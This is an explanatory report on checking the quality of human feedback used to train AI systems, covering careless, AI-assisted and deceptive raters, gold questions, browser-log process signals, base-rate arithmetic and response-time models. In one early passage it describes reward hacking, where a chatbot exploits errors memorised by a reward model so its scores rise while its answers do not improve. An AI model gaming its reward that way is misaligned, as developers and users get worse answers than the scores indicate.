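# Judging human feedback by how it was produced rather than by what it says

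## How human feedback is checked, and what can go wrong with a rater

In machine learning, human feedback means the ratings, comparisons and written answers that people produce to train or test AI systems. Most of these people are paid. Large AI companies tend to hire them through contracting firms, and academic researchers find them on crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, which offer small tasks to a large pool of registered workers. A rater is anyone paid to judge, compare, label or write such material, or to answer a research survey.

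Developers who buy feedback receive finished judgements. They add checks because the labels don't show whether a rater read everything carefully or clicked at random. An output check tests the feedback using only what the rater submitted. A process signal is a record of how the rater worked, including time taken, keystrokes, pasted text, edits, scrolling and switches to another window.

### From a comparison to a trained model

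In a preference comparison, the rater sees a user's prompt and two AI answers, and picks the better answer. Suppose the user asks whether bleach and vinegar make a good bathroom cleaner. Answer A is a two-sentence warning that the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Answer B is longer and friendlier, and contains a recipe for the mixture. A careful rater picks A, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are added to the dataset as one row.

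*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard uses for such rows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. RLHF aims at "increasing the probability of preferred answers" and lowering that of the others (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a reward model (*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, 2026).

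The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this adjustment pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

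The procedure does not distinguish mistaken rows from sound ones, and mistakes on easy items have a large effect. The less probable a label is under the model, the more it changes the model. Suppose a reward model already has the bleach pair right, with d = 2, so that P is about 0.88. A new row that records A as the winner pushes d upward with a strength of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. A row that wrongly records B pulls d downward with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as much.

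Errors in the feedback then affect the chatbot. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how reward models memorise erroneous patterns, which the chatbot then exploits during training. Its scores rise while its answers get no better, a failure called reward hacking. *RE-PO* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which ten percentage points of extra label noise could lower the trained model's win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins, by tens of points.

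Existing datasets may contain a lot of noise. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite reports of noise rates above 20% in many of them, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons from Anthropic. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of bad work, because two attentive people can prefer different answers, and a method that looks for improbable labels will probably count some of this disagreement as error.

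### The careless, the AI-assisted and the deceptive rater

A careless rater answers without the attention the task needs. On the bleach pair, such a rater glances at the two blocks of text and clicks B because it is longer, or because the cursor is already there. Liu, Wang and colleagues model this rater as attending fully to a share η of the items and labelling the rest by coin flip. If every pair is clear-cut, a rater with η = 0.8 therefore gets one in ten wrong on average, which is half of the fifth they labelled at random.

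An AI-assisted rater submits a chatbot's answer or judgement where the task called for their own. Given the bleach question, this rater copies it and both answers into a chatbot, asks which is better, clicks accordingly and pastes the chatbot's reasons into the comment box. The chatbot very likely picks A, which is the correct label. But the developer paid for a human opinion and didn't get one, and on questions of taste or values, that opinion was all they were paying for. There is some evidence that answers also vary less from person to person when raters use chatbots. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk a survey about drones and privacy while a script logged their behaviour. On one open question, the answers of suspected chatbot users were longer than the others, covered more themes and resembled each other more.

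A deceptive rater understands the task and deliberately gives a false judgement. They read both answers, see that A is right, and record B.

All of this happens in commercial work. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed a contractor who lost a job after turning to AI for "a little boost". Another, who had worked on models for various companies, described paying no attention and choosing at random, or picking the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. The second contractor was sometimes careless and sometimes deceptive, so it is safer to apply the three terms to a piece of work than to a person.

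Deception does more damage per label than carelessness. Suppose a rater labels 90 of 100 clear comparisons correctly. If the rater flips a coin on the other 10, about 95 labels will be right, but if the rater deliberately picks the worse answer on those 10, only 90 will be. Coin-flip errors are also spread across both answers and all topics, while a deceptive rater can concentrate errors on a chosen topic or consistently favor one kind of answer.

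Some bad labels come from people who did nothing wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, for people who had scored the same exchange more than once. One rater had given a routine greeting ("Hello", answered with an offer of help) scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers think this happened because the rater had no real preference about a greeting. Inattention is the obvious alternative explanation, but they report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks. Any check that treats inconsistency as proof of bad faith will flag people like this rater.

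### Output checks

The oldest output check is the gold question, an item with a known answer, such as the bleach pair, mixed in with the real items. A rater who flips coins passes one such question half the time, but passes five in a row only about 3% of the time. Good gold questions are hard to write for preference work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two requirements for them. The answer must be close to certain, because otherwise an honest rater can fail for having a different taste. The item must also have the same format as the ordinary ones, because otherwise a rater can spot the gold questions and answer only those items carefully.

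Survey researchers often use a cruder test, the attention check, which tells people which option to select. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), where people labelled posts about well-being, the researchers put three attention checks in every bundle of 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two. This rule can catch careless raters, but it does little to stop someone using a chatbot, since, as Xu and Malkin note, chatbots handle typical attention checks at least as well as people do.

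An agreement check compares one rater's answers with those of others on the same items. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected judgements about how long things last, with five answers per task, and removed unreliable answers until agreement reached a set level. The measure was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The threshold was 0.6 and the final average was 0.68. A figure reached this way needs careful interpretation, because removing dissenters until the rest agree raises alpha whether or not the dissenters were wrong.

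When people can reasonably disagree about a comparison, a rater's agreement with an expert is only weak evidence that the rater is paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that a rater should match an expert who checks the same comparisons at a rate of (1 + cη)/2, where η is again the share of items the rater attends to and c measures how strongly the rater and the expert lean the same way on the typical pair. On close calls, c is small. With c = 0.2, a fully attentive rater matches the expert 60% of the time, one who skips a fifth of the items 58%, and one who flips a coin on every item 50%. A few dozen items are too few to distinguish 60% from 58%. For three of the four real preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked items per rater. They point out that a company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the rating.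 Two other methods don't need an expert. One is to ask the same rater the same question twice, and the other is peer prediction, which scores raters by the statistical relation between their answers.

When feedback includes written text, a reviewer can also read it for signs of AI, such as stock vocabulary, uniformly polished prose, or too much detail for the question. Two reviewers did this for Xu and Malkin's survey and agreed fairly well (an alpha of 0.72). Of the participants they suspected, 80% had also been flagged by copy-and-paste logs or had admitted using AI, and the other 6 had not. The reviewers did not suspect 11 others who had been identified in those ways. Xu and Malkin think the reviewers did well because people now make little effort to hide their AI use, and they expect this success to fade. Reviewers can't use this check when raters only click A or B, because there is no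 text to read.

### What a browser script can and cannot record

Process signals usually come from a script, a small program in the task's web page that runs in the rater's browser. The script stores each event in the page with a timestamp and sends it to the researcher's server. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) documents one such logger, which samples the mouse position every 100 milliseconds and records keyboard shortcuts, every change of a selected option, and each copy, cut and paste, including the pasted text.

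Keystrokes allow finer measurements. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) lists the time between key presses, how long the person holds each key down, and how often they use backspace. Someone composing a sentence hesitates and goes back, so very smooth typing may point to a machine. The same guide recommends logging attempts to paste, even on pages that block pasting. For a comparison task without any writing, the useful measurements are time spent, cursor movement, departures from the page, and scrolling, which shows whether the end of the longer answer was ever on the screen. Researchers on Mechanical Turk called predicting the quality of work from such logs "task fingerprinting".

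The PageFocus script determines whether and how often someone leaves a page for another window or tab. Diedenhofen and Musch built it to detect cheating on online tests and made it available in *A JavaScript paradata tool to detect window switching behavior*.

The script can record that a rater left the page and came back, but not what they opened in between. It can also miss the departure if it only checks whether the page is visible. According to Mozilla's *Using the Page Visibility API*, a browser reports a page as hidden when the user minimises it, covers it completely or moves to another tab, and as visible as long as any part of it shows. A rater could therefore use a chatbot in a window beside the task without changing that status. A script that also tracks focus, meaning which window receives the user's typing and clicks, would detect the switch to the chatbot window, but neither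 check would detect a rater using a phone.

Xu and Malkin found several more gaps. A rater who takes a screenshot of the page and gives the image to a chatbot produces no copy event, so they added a second rule that flags anyone who pastes at least once per open question. Someone who retypes a chatbot's answer would pass both rules, though Xu and Malkin doubt that many people do this, since it saves no time. Raters can also switch the script off. In the version of the survey that blocked copying and pasting, 13.7% of the responses arrived without any keystroke data, which happened in no other version, so the missing data was itself a warning sign.

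### Direct and indirect evidence

Every output check depends on something besides the rater's own answer. A gold question needs a known answer, an agreement check needs other raters, and a check for AI style needs a style that a reviewer can recognise. All three are scarce in preference data, because many items have no correct answer, extra raters cost money, and a click has no writing style. Process signals don't require any of them. For example, a researcher doesn't need to know which answer was better to see that a rater spent three seconds on 600 words.

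The log doesn't directly measure the quality of a judgement. Someone has to infer quality from behaviour, and plausible inferences turn out to be wrong. For example, Cox reports that reviewers of OpenAI's contractors watch for fast finishes, which seem an obvious sign of chatbot use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, the suspected chatbot users were if anything slower, with a median of about 607 seconds against 372 for the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no support for flagging people who finish fast. Mouse clicks did not distinguish the groups. Frequent tab switching did, but with many false positives and false negatives. Copying and pasting worked best, though a single event meant little, since nearly a third of all responses contained one. Xu and Malkin flagged someone only if they copied a passage of the survey and also pasted in text from elsewhere,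 each at least ten words long.

Which raters a check can catch also depends on what the check needs. On the bleach pair, the careless rater has an even chance of failing the gold question, and the log shows only a few seconds of activity. The AI-assisted rater gets the gold question right, but the log shows copying and window switches. The deceptive rater who recognises a gold question answers it correctly and lies on the next item, and the log accurately shows careful reading.

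Projects therefore mix the two kinds of check. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* combined its agreement threshold with a minimum of five seconds per task, and *Whose Assessment of Distress?* added a flag for participants who selected and copied text. Prolific sells researchers a ready-made process check that analyses "behavior, not the words themselves" (*What are authenticity checks?*). Its test for chatbot use covers only free-text questions, so it can't be used on tasks where raters choose A or B.

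### False positives and base rates

Any check will flag some honest raters. The share of honest raters it flags is its false positive rate. Even when that rate is low, a large share of the flags can be wrong if the base rate of misconduct (how common it is) is also low.

Suppose, for illustration, that 9% of 1,000 raters use AI, and that a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 81 of the 90 AI users and about 46 of the 910 others, so 64% of the roughly 127 flagged raters used AI. If only 2% of raters use AI, the same check flags 18 of the 20 AI users and 49 of the 980 others, so only about 27% of the flagged raters used AI.

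| Raters who use AI | AI users flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 81 of 90 | about 46 of 910 | 64% |
| 2% | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 27% |

In the second case, nearly three out of four flagged people did nothing wrong. Catching more AI users barely helps, because even if the check found all 20, only 29% of the people it flagged would have used AI. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to about 65%.

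Prolific's authenticity checks show the same effect. Its *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that the checks caught 78.9% of AI-generated responses in testing, with a false positive rate of 0.6%, and that 98.7% of flags were correct. The reported overall accuracy of 88.4% implies that about half of the test responses came from AI. Prolific's audits put AI-assisted answering among its participants below 1%. If the test rates carry over to a pool of 1,000 people in which 1% use AI, the checks would flag about eight AI users and six honest people, so only 57% of flags would be correct. At the 8% that Xu and Malkin flagged in their basic survey on Prolific, 92% of flags would be correct, so a buyer needs to know the base rate to judge how likely a flag is to be right.

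In the 2% example, requiring a second, independent check with the same error rates to agree would raise the share of correct flags from 27% to 87%. Real checks are rarely independent, though. An honest rater who drafts answers in a separate editor, for example, will trigger both a paste alarm and a window-switch alarm.

The consequences of being flagged vary. Prolific's help page for participants, *What are authenticity checks*, describes a flag as "a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision", and tells people whose work a researcher has rejected to message that researcher and explain. Contractors may have less opportunity to explain. Mercor, a company that supplies raters for OpenAI's projects, told Cox that it removes an expert from a project as soon as it confirms AI use.

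## Predicting work quality from browser logs on Mechanical Turk

The idea of judging online work by how people did it dates from 2011, when *Instrumenting the Crowd* introduced task fingerprinting on Mechanical Turk. Rzeszotarski and Kittur wanted to judge a submission from the browser log alone. This would suit tasks such as tagging photos, where many different answers are acceptable and disagreement between raters means little.

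### From browser events to a fingerprint

Rzeszotarski and Kittur illustrate the idea with two raters tagging a photo. The text boxes are below the photo, so both have to scroll. The diligent rater scrolls down, clicks the first box, waits 1.1 seconds and types "outside". The rater then scrolls back up to the photo, spends 1.8 seconds there, returns to the second box and types "playing". The lazy rater scrolls down, types "man", presses the tab key, types "dog" without a pause, and submits 5.3 seconds later. A buyer who sees only the tags might accept both pairs, but the logs clearly differ.

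To predict work quality, the system first uses a browser script to log the rater's clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movement and changes of focus. At the end of the task, the rater presses a button to share the log.

Raw logs are unwieldy because a single sweep of the mouse produces many events. The server divides mouse movement and scrolling into units of 200 pixels, then merges consecutive events of the same type into one entry with the total distance. Merging also keeps raters from looking busy by scrolling continuously, because the log shows one long scroll instead of hundreds of events.

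Compressing the log can hide pauses, when the rater may be looking at the photo. The server therefore adds a delay event for every 200 milliseconds the rater does nothing. The diligent rater's 1.8-second pause becomes about nine delay events.

The system then calculates summary features for the whole session. They include the total time, the distance scrolled, the time spent away from the page, the delay before the rater starts typing in a box, and the number of clicks, key presses, pastes, backspaces, and different characters typed.

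The last step is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into groups. Rzeszotarski and Kittur used decision trees, which sort cases using a short series of tests, such as whether the rater clicked more than a certain number of times. To predict a score instead of a category, they used a regression model. Both kinds of model learn from submissions whose quality someone has already judged, so someone still has to check some of the work itself at the start.

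The choice of features can reverse a model's ranking of raters. In the photo example, the lazy rater's pauses add up to 5.3 seconds and the diligent rater's to 2.9, so a model that used total pause time would rank the lazy rater higher. A model that used the delay before typing would rank them correctly.

### Nouns, tags and reading questions

In the first experiment, raters saw lists of 40 words and ticked the nouns, an average of 11 per list. Rzeszotarski and Kittur paid five cents a list, a fairly generous rate, to attract cheats. They received 185 submissions with usable logs from 21 people. The average accuracy was 83%, but an untouched form would have scored 73%, since leaving a verb unticked counts as correct. Many raters probably made very little effort, since someone who ticked half the nouns and nothing else would have scored 86%.

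Rzeszotarski and Kittur set the pass mark at 80%, which a rater could reach by finding three nouns and making no wrong ticks. Of the submissions, 116 passed and 69 failed. Their first decision tree classified 83.2% of submissions correctly, compared with 63% for predicting a pass every time. The tree used the number of clicks, the number of boxes the rater touched, and the gap between the time in the log and the time Mechanical Turk reported. That gap averaged 21 seconds, partly because raters often accept several tasks at once and leave some open while they finish others.

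This result is weaker evidence for process signals than it looks. A form without any ticks fails automatically, so the number of boxes a rater touched almost measures the answer itself. Rzeszotarski and Kittur noticed this and built a second tree using only scrolling, mouse movement and the time gap. It was right 78.3% of the time, still well above 63%.

Predicting the exact score was harder. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.33, so the logs accounted for about 11% of the variation. Adding the rater's identity to the model raised the correlation to 0.89, or about 80% of the variation. Raters had done almost nine lists each on average, and their work was of similar quality from one list to the next. For raters whose work had already been scored, identity therefore predicted accuracy much better than behaviour did.

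In the second experiment, raters wrote three to five tags for each of four images. Rzeszotarski and Kittur told half of them to cheat cleverly by doing as little as they could without an inattentive buyer noticing. Many of them still submitted acceptable tags. They may have misunderstood the instruction, or cheating cleverly may have been more work than doing the task. The researchers dropped the comparison and pooled all 114 usable submissions, which came from 52 raters.

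Two judges read the tags and marked 17 submissions as clear cheating. A decision tree that used only the number of different characters typed and the total time agreed with them in 93.0% of cases. Calling every submission honest would have been right in 85% of cases, so the tree cut errors from 17 to 8. The character count is again close to an output measure, because a rater who types fewer or shorter tags will usually use fewer different letters. In a more demanding test, limited to the 81 submissions of acceptable quality or better, the predicted and actual quality ratings still had a correlation of 0.46, so the logs were useful for more than detecting blank forms.

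The third experiment had 63 usable submissions from 45 raters, who read a passage and answered nine questions about it. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.26, so the predictions explained about 7% of the variation in scores. Browser logs capture little about comprehension. Pasting was a sign of chatbot use in Xu and Malkin's survey, but here it often went with good work, because many successful raters copied their short written answer straight from the passage.

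### Training on fewer labels and on other tasks

A buyer who has to score every submission to train the model gains nothing from it. Rzeszotarski and Kittur therefore repeated the first two experiments with smaller training sets. With 20% of the submissions scored (37 word lists or 23 sets of tags), the predictions for the rest still correlated significantly with actual quality, but with only 5% or 10% of the tagging data they did not.

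They also trained a model on the reading task and applied it to the noun task without giving it any scored word lists. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.49 with actual accuracy. Oddly, this is higher than the 0.33 from the model trained on the noun task itself, and they do not explain why. One possible reason is that the reading model gave weight to clicks, and raters who clicked more in the noun task had usually found more nouns. The result is encouraging for buyers with a new task and no scored examples, but it comes from a single pair of tasks, both of which involved reading text and clicking boxes.

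Browsers differed in how they reported focus and special keys, and extensions that block scripts stopped the logging. A logging script can also send sensitive data without the rater noticing, which is one reason Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked raters to opt in. They expected the method to work best alongside gold questions or agreement checks.

In 2016, Gabriella Kazai and Imed Zitouni recorded trained judges doing the same tasks as ordinary raters and used the judges' behaviour as the standard. According to *MmmTurkey* (Dang, Hutson and Lease, 2016), the logs contained 160 features per person, including the time between particular events. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method nearly doubled classification accuracy in some tasks but is hard to scale because it needs trained judges.

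### Search results and the 70.3% figure

Neither of these teams released its code or data, which made their results hard to check. Dang and colleagues responded with free logging software for Mechanical Turk. Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues used it for a larger study, *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018), and published the logs.

Raters judged whether a web page was relevant to a search topic. The logs covered 3,984 judgements by 106 people on 2,294 different pairs of page and topic. The researchers counted a judgement as correct if it matched an existing expert judgement, as about 66% did. The models had to predict whether each judgement was correct.

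Goyal and colleagues built three models that used only logs. The first used totals and averages, much as in 2011, with some extra measures of the time between events.

The second model used the order of events. It counted how often short patterns occurred in a session, such as two clicks, then any event, then a click and a scroll. Like the first model, it was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

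The third model grouped sessions that were similar in both order and timing, and predicted that a judgement would be correct if most judgements in its group were. Suppose two raters both click, scroll and click again, one with gaps of 2 and 3 seconds between events and the other with gaps of 20 and 10 seconds. The method divides the shorter gap by the longer one for each pair, which gives 0.1 and 0.3, and averages the results to get 0.2. It then multiplies this by the share of each session that the matching events take up. Here that share is 1, because the sessions match from start to finish, so the score stays at 0.2. Identical sessions would score 1, so these two are quite different despite having the same events in the same order.

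The paper's hybrid model, which combined event sequences with the raters' past answers, predicted correct labels with 70.3% accuracy. The best model that used only logs reached 68.4% on the same test. The introduction gives the hybrid model's figure as the accuracy of the paper's approach to predicting correct labels from behaviour.

| Model | Information used | Raters may appear in training data | All raters new |
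|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "correct" | None | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Past answers | Each rater's record | 69.6% | Not applicable |
| Single decision tree, as in 2011 | Logs | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| Totals and averages | Logs | 67.4% | 67.9% |
| Event sequences | Logs | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Groups of similar sessions | Logs | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| Event sequences and past answers | Logs and record | 70.3% | Not applicable |

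The past-answers model uses pages with known answers to estimate how often each rater calls a relevant page relevant and an irrelevant page irrelevant. Its accuracy was 69.6% without the logs, and adding them gained 0.7 percentage points, or about 28 of 3,984 judgements. In a sample of this size, an accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of about 0.7 points even if every judgement were independent, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two models' errors directly would be more precise, but Goyal and colleagues do not report that comparison.

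The decision tree modelled on the 2011 study did worse than always predicting "correct". This was partly because it was a single tree, since a random forest with the same features scored about six points higher. The rest of the difference from 2011 probably comes from the task. In the noun experiment, every correct answer except a blank form required a click, whereas a rater can judge a web page rightly or wrongly with the same few clicks.

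### Raters without a history

Logs are more useful when the rater is new. Many people on Mechanical Turk do a few tasks for a buyer and never come back, so the buyer has no past answers to judge them by. Goyal and colleagues simulated this by testing only on raters who had not appeared in training. The past-answers model was then of no use, but the event-sequence model still reached 68.8%, compared with 65.6% for the constant guess.

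The log models did slightly better on new raters than on the easier test. This suggests that they had learned something about good and bad sessions in general, not just the habits of particular raters. Rzeszotarski and Kittur's 2011 experiments could not rule out that their models had learned only those habits, because they let the same raters appear in both training and test data.

The gain for new raters was still only 3.2 points, or about 127 judgements. Goyal and colleagues also tried to predict each rater's accuracy over their last five judgements, again with little improvement. For new raters, the best log model had a typical error (root mean squared error) of about 22 percentage points, compared with 24 for a model that predicted the average for everyone. A buyer could use such predictions to decide whose work to review first, but they are far too imprecise to justify refusing to pay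 anyone.

### Weighted votes and fewer labels

A weak prediction can still be useful when several raters judge the same item. Goyal and colleagues used the logs to weight votes. Suppose two raters call a page relevant and a third calls it irrelevant. The model gives each of the first two judgements a 0.4 chance of being correct, and the third a 0.9 chance. A majority vote would choose "relevant", but the weighted vote chooses "irrelevant" by 0.9 to 0.8.

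Combined labels weighted by the event-sequence model were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 64.9% for majority voting and 66.7% for a standard method that estimates each rater's reliability from agreement with the others. Dropping only the labels with the lowest confidence gave the best results. Stricter filtering gave worse results because it often left just one label, and several doubtful labels together were more accurate than the single most trusted one.

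This looks like the study's strongest result, but 1,170 of the 2,294 pairs had only one logged judgement, and weighting a single vote changes nothing. The whole gain of seven points must therefore come from the remaining pairs, where it amounts to more than 14 points. That is surprisingly large for a model that beat a constant guess by about three points on single judgements. More than half of the remaining pairs had exactly two judgements, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties that a majority vote can't settle. The baseline also seems to depend on such details, since majority voting scored 66.2% on these data in another experiment in the same paper, instead of 64.9%.

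The logs can also help a buyer decide when to stop paying for more labels. In a simulation with the existing data, Goyal and colleagues started with one label per pair and used the logs to estimate how likely it was to be correct. If the estimate was low enough to justify paying for another label, the program added the next one and recalculated. It used 3,626 labels instead of 3,984, or 9% fewer, and accuracy rose from 66.2% to 67.4%.

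The 9% figure understates the method in one respect, because every pair needs at least one label. The program could have avoided only the 1,690 extra labels, and it avoided 358 of them, or about a fifth. But the comparison was with a buyer who pays for every available label. A rule that stops buying labels for a pair as soon as two raters agree would also save money, without any logs. Goyal and colleagues did not test such a rule, so it is unclear how much of the saving is due to the logs.

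### Tasks where the work is visible

Later research suggests that logs are more useful when the rater has to do something intricate on the screen. For *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing based on Fine-Grained Behavioral Features* (2021), Pei, Yang and colleagues asked 258 raters on another platform, Figure Eight, to draw boxes around all the people in a set of photos. They then tested how well the earlier methods separated good work from bad. The 2011-style decision tree scored 65.4%, again just below the 66.3% from always guessing the same answer, while the random forests from the 2018 study reached about 74%.

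When Pei and colleagues logged each box separately and added information about the photo, prediction accuracy rose to 83.4%. The detailed logs alone gave 83.1%. Raters who moved the mouse slowly just before starting or finishing a box tended to draw it more accurately. In this task, the log records the careful movements that produce a good box, whereas judging relevance or choosing between two AI answers happens mostly in the rater's head.

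A model given only the size and visual complexity of each photo, and nothing about the rater, scored 75.8%, slightly more than the 2018 log models. Some work that looks careless may be due to a difficult item, so a buyer who compares raters needs to check that they had similar items.

A second experiment by Pei and colleagues shows how process checks can misjudge efficient people. Raters labelled the emotion in each line of a dialogue. The researchers flagged a line if the rater had spent less than half a second on it and had not clicked, typed or selected anything there. In one session, all 14 lines of a dialogue changed to "neutral" within a tenth of a second, clearly the work of an automatic tool. The researchers inspected 200 flagged lines by hand and judged 14 of the flags wrong. Some raters had used a tool to fill in a default answer and then corrected the lines that needed it. The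 rule also missed people who clicked through by hand and chose "anger" for every line of one dialogue and "joy" for every line of the next, even though the pattern is obvious from their answers.

Li and colleagues found similar mistakes in a project where volunteers mark obstacles and missing kerb ramps in street photos. Their model combined behaviour, such as zooming in or adding a comment, with knowledge about streets, such as the distance to the nearest junction. It wrongly rejected some labels because the volunteer had not zoomed in, even though the problem was obvious without zooming. In a town that was not in the training data, the model classified 78.3% of labels correctly, which sounds better than the earlier results. But if the researchers calculated this figure and the reported precision and recall over the same labels, the three figures imply that about 85% of the labels there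 were right, so accepting every label would have scored higher. The model may be more useful for prompting people than for grading them. In a trial with 34 participants, those who received warnings about likely mistakes while they worked placed labels more precisely and were no slower.

### What has changed since 2018

The Mechanical Turk studies had few raters. The three experiments in 2011 had 21, 52 and 45, and the 2018 study had 106. A few unusual raters who each did many tasks could have noticeably affected the results, especially in the noun experiment.

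Both studies also predate ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022. When they were done, raters who made no effort usually produced poor work, so the models learned to connect signs of low effort with wrong answers. A rater with a chatbot can now submit a correct answer with little effort. A model trained the same way today would learn to treat the log of such a session as a sign of good work, because its training examples would include correct answers that raters had copied and pasted. If a buyer wants the rater's own judgement, the training labels have to record whose judgement each answer reflects, and an expert can't determine that by checking the answers.

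*Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) studied a website where people forecast political events, and grouped the forecasters by the sequence of pages and charts they had opened. One group mostly looked at a chart of the average forecast and then submitted exactly that number. Their forecasts were as accurate as the crowd's but added no information.

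## Response times and reading patterns when raters compare two answers

The simplest process signal is the time a rater takes, which most survey software can record without extra work. Psychologists use it to find people who click through questionnaires without reading them. Reading a question takes a minimum amount of time, so anyone who answers faster can't have read it.

### Cut-offs for questionnaires

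Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, estimate that 5% to 15% of survey responses are clearly careless, and think that many more people are careless for part of a survey. They describe a cut-off of two seconds per question, which Huang and other psychologists proposed in 2012. On a page of 20 questions, the researcher flags anyone who takes less than 40 seconds, then adds up each person's flagged pages. Timing pages separately catches people who rush through only part of a survey, which the total time can hide. Someone who rushes and then takes a break in the middle of a page will still avoid a flag.

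Tests suggest that the main drop in answer quality comes at a shorter time than the convenient cutoff of two seconds per question. *Response Speed and Response Consistency as Mutually Validating Indicators of Data Quality* (2017) compared people's speed on several questionnaires with the consistency of their answers. Consistency dropped sharply when people took less than one second per question.

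*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* found a similar threshold in 33,626 short questionnaires about students' moods. People who feel anxious rarely feel relaxed, so ratings of the two feelings should move in opposite directions. But when students spent one second or less per question, the ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.04). Only 44 questionnaires (0.13%) were that fast, and the median was 3.9 seconds per question.

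So a cut-off that flags only implausibly fast answers may flag very few people. In the same data, about 1.2% of questionnaires had nearly the same rating for every question, including both "anxious" and "relaxed", which is nine times as many as the speed rule caught. Some of those students may have answered carefully and felt a little of everything, but others were probably careless and took more than a second per click.

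Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, review earlier experiments in which response time separated careful from careless participants very well. They also cite a warning about simulations: indirect checks, which include response time, detected noticeably fewer careless people when the careless answers came from humans instead of a computer. *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* reports that researchers still have no agreed cut-off for response time, and it used average page times instead.

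### Long texts and easy choices

Questionnaire items are usually a line long and share one answer scale, so a single response-time cutoff can suit all of them. Preference comparisons vary much more in length. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), the prompt and two answers together ranged from 52 to 825 words. At an illustrative five words per second, the shortest comparison would take about 10 seconds to read in full and the longest 165 seconds.

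Researchers nevertheless use fixed cut-offs. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of a new interface for comparing answers, excluded participants who spent less than 10 seconds per response. This cut-off removes people who click at once, but on an 825-word comparison it would still keep someone who had read about 50 words.

A limit in seconds per word would account for the length of the answers but not for the difficulty of the comparison. In the bleach example, a rater who sees that answer B contains a recipe for a toxic mixture can stop reading and choose A. A rater comparing two competent explanations of a tax rule may have to read both to the end and then think. The first rater will look hasty in the log, even though nothing in the rest of answer B could have changed the right choice.

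### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe such decisions with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, the rater's evidence is a score that starts at zero. The score moves at random from moment to moment, but drifts on average towards the answer the rater favours, at a rate v. The rater chooses the favoured answer if the score reaches an upper bound a first, and the other answer if it reaches −a first.

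The drift v measures how clear the choice is for this rater. The bound a measures how much evidence the rater wants before answering, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) calls conservativeness. A rater in a hurry has a low bound. If the random movement has a variance of one per unit of time, the model gives

P(favoured answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av),

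where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a score difference of 2av. The second adds a prediction about time. The units of time are arbitrary, so only the ratios between times matter.

| Rater | Pair | a | v | Chooses favoured answer | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Easy | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
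| Careful | Hard | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Somewhat hasty | Hard | 0.7 | 0.2 | 57% | 0.49 |
| Very hasty | Easy | 0.3 | 2 | 77% | 0.08 |
| Very hasty | Hard | 0.3 | 0.2 | 53% | 0.09 |

The careful rater takes twice as long on the hard pair as on the easy pair, but chooses the favoured answer much less often. This rater would give conflicting answers about 48% of the time if asked the same hard question twice. On the easy pair, the very hasty rater is six times faster than the careful one and chooses the favoured answer 21 percentage points less often. The difference is only seven points on the hard pair, because the careful rater is close to guessing there.

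A fast response can therefore reflect either an easy pair or a hasty rater. The careful rater on the easy pair takes almost exactly as long as the somewhat hasty rater on the hard pair, but the careful rater chooses the favoured answer 98% of the time and the somewhat hasty rater 57%. A cut-off of 0.2 would usually separate the very hasty rater from the careful one. Raising it to 0.5 to catch the somewhat hasty rater would also catch the careful rater on many easy pairs.

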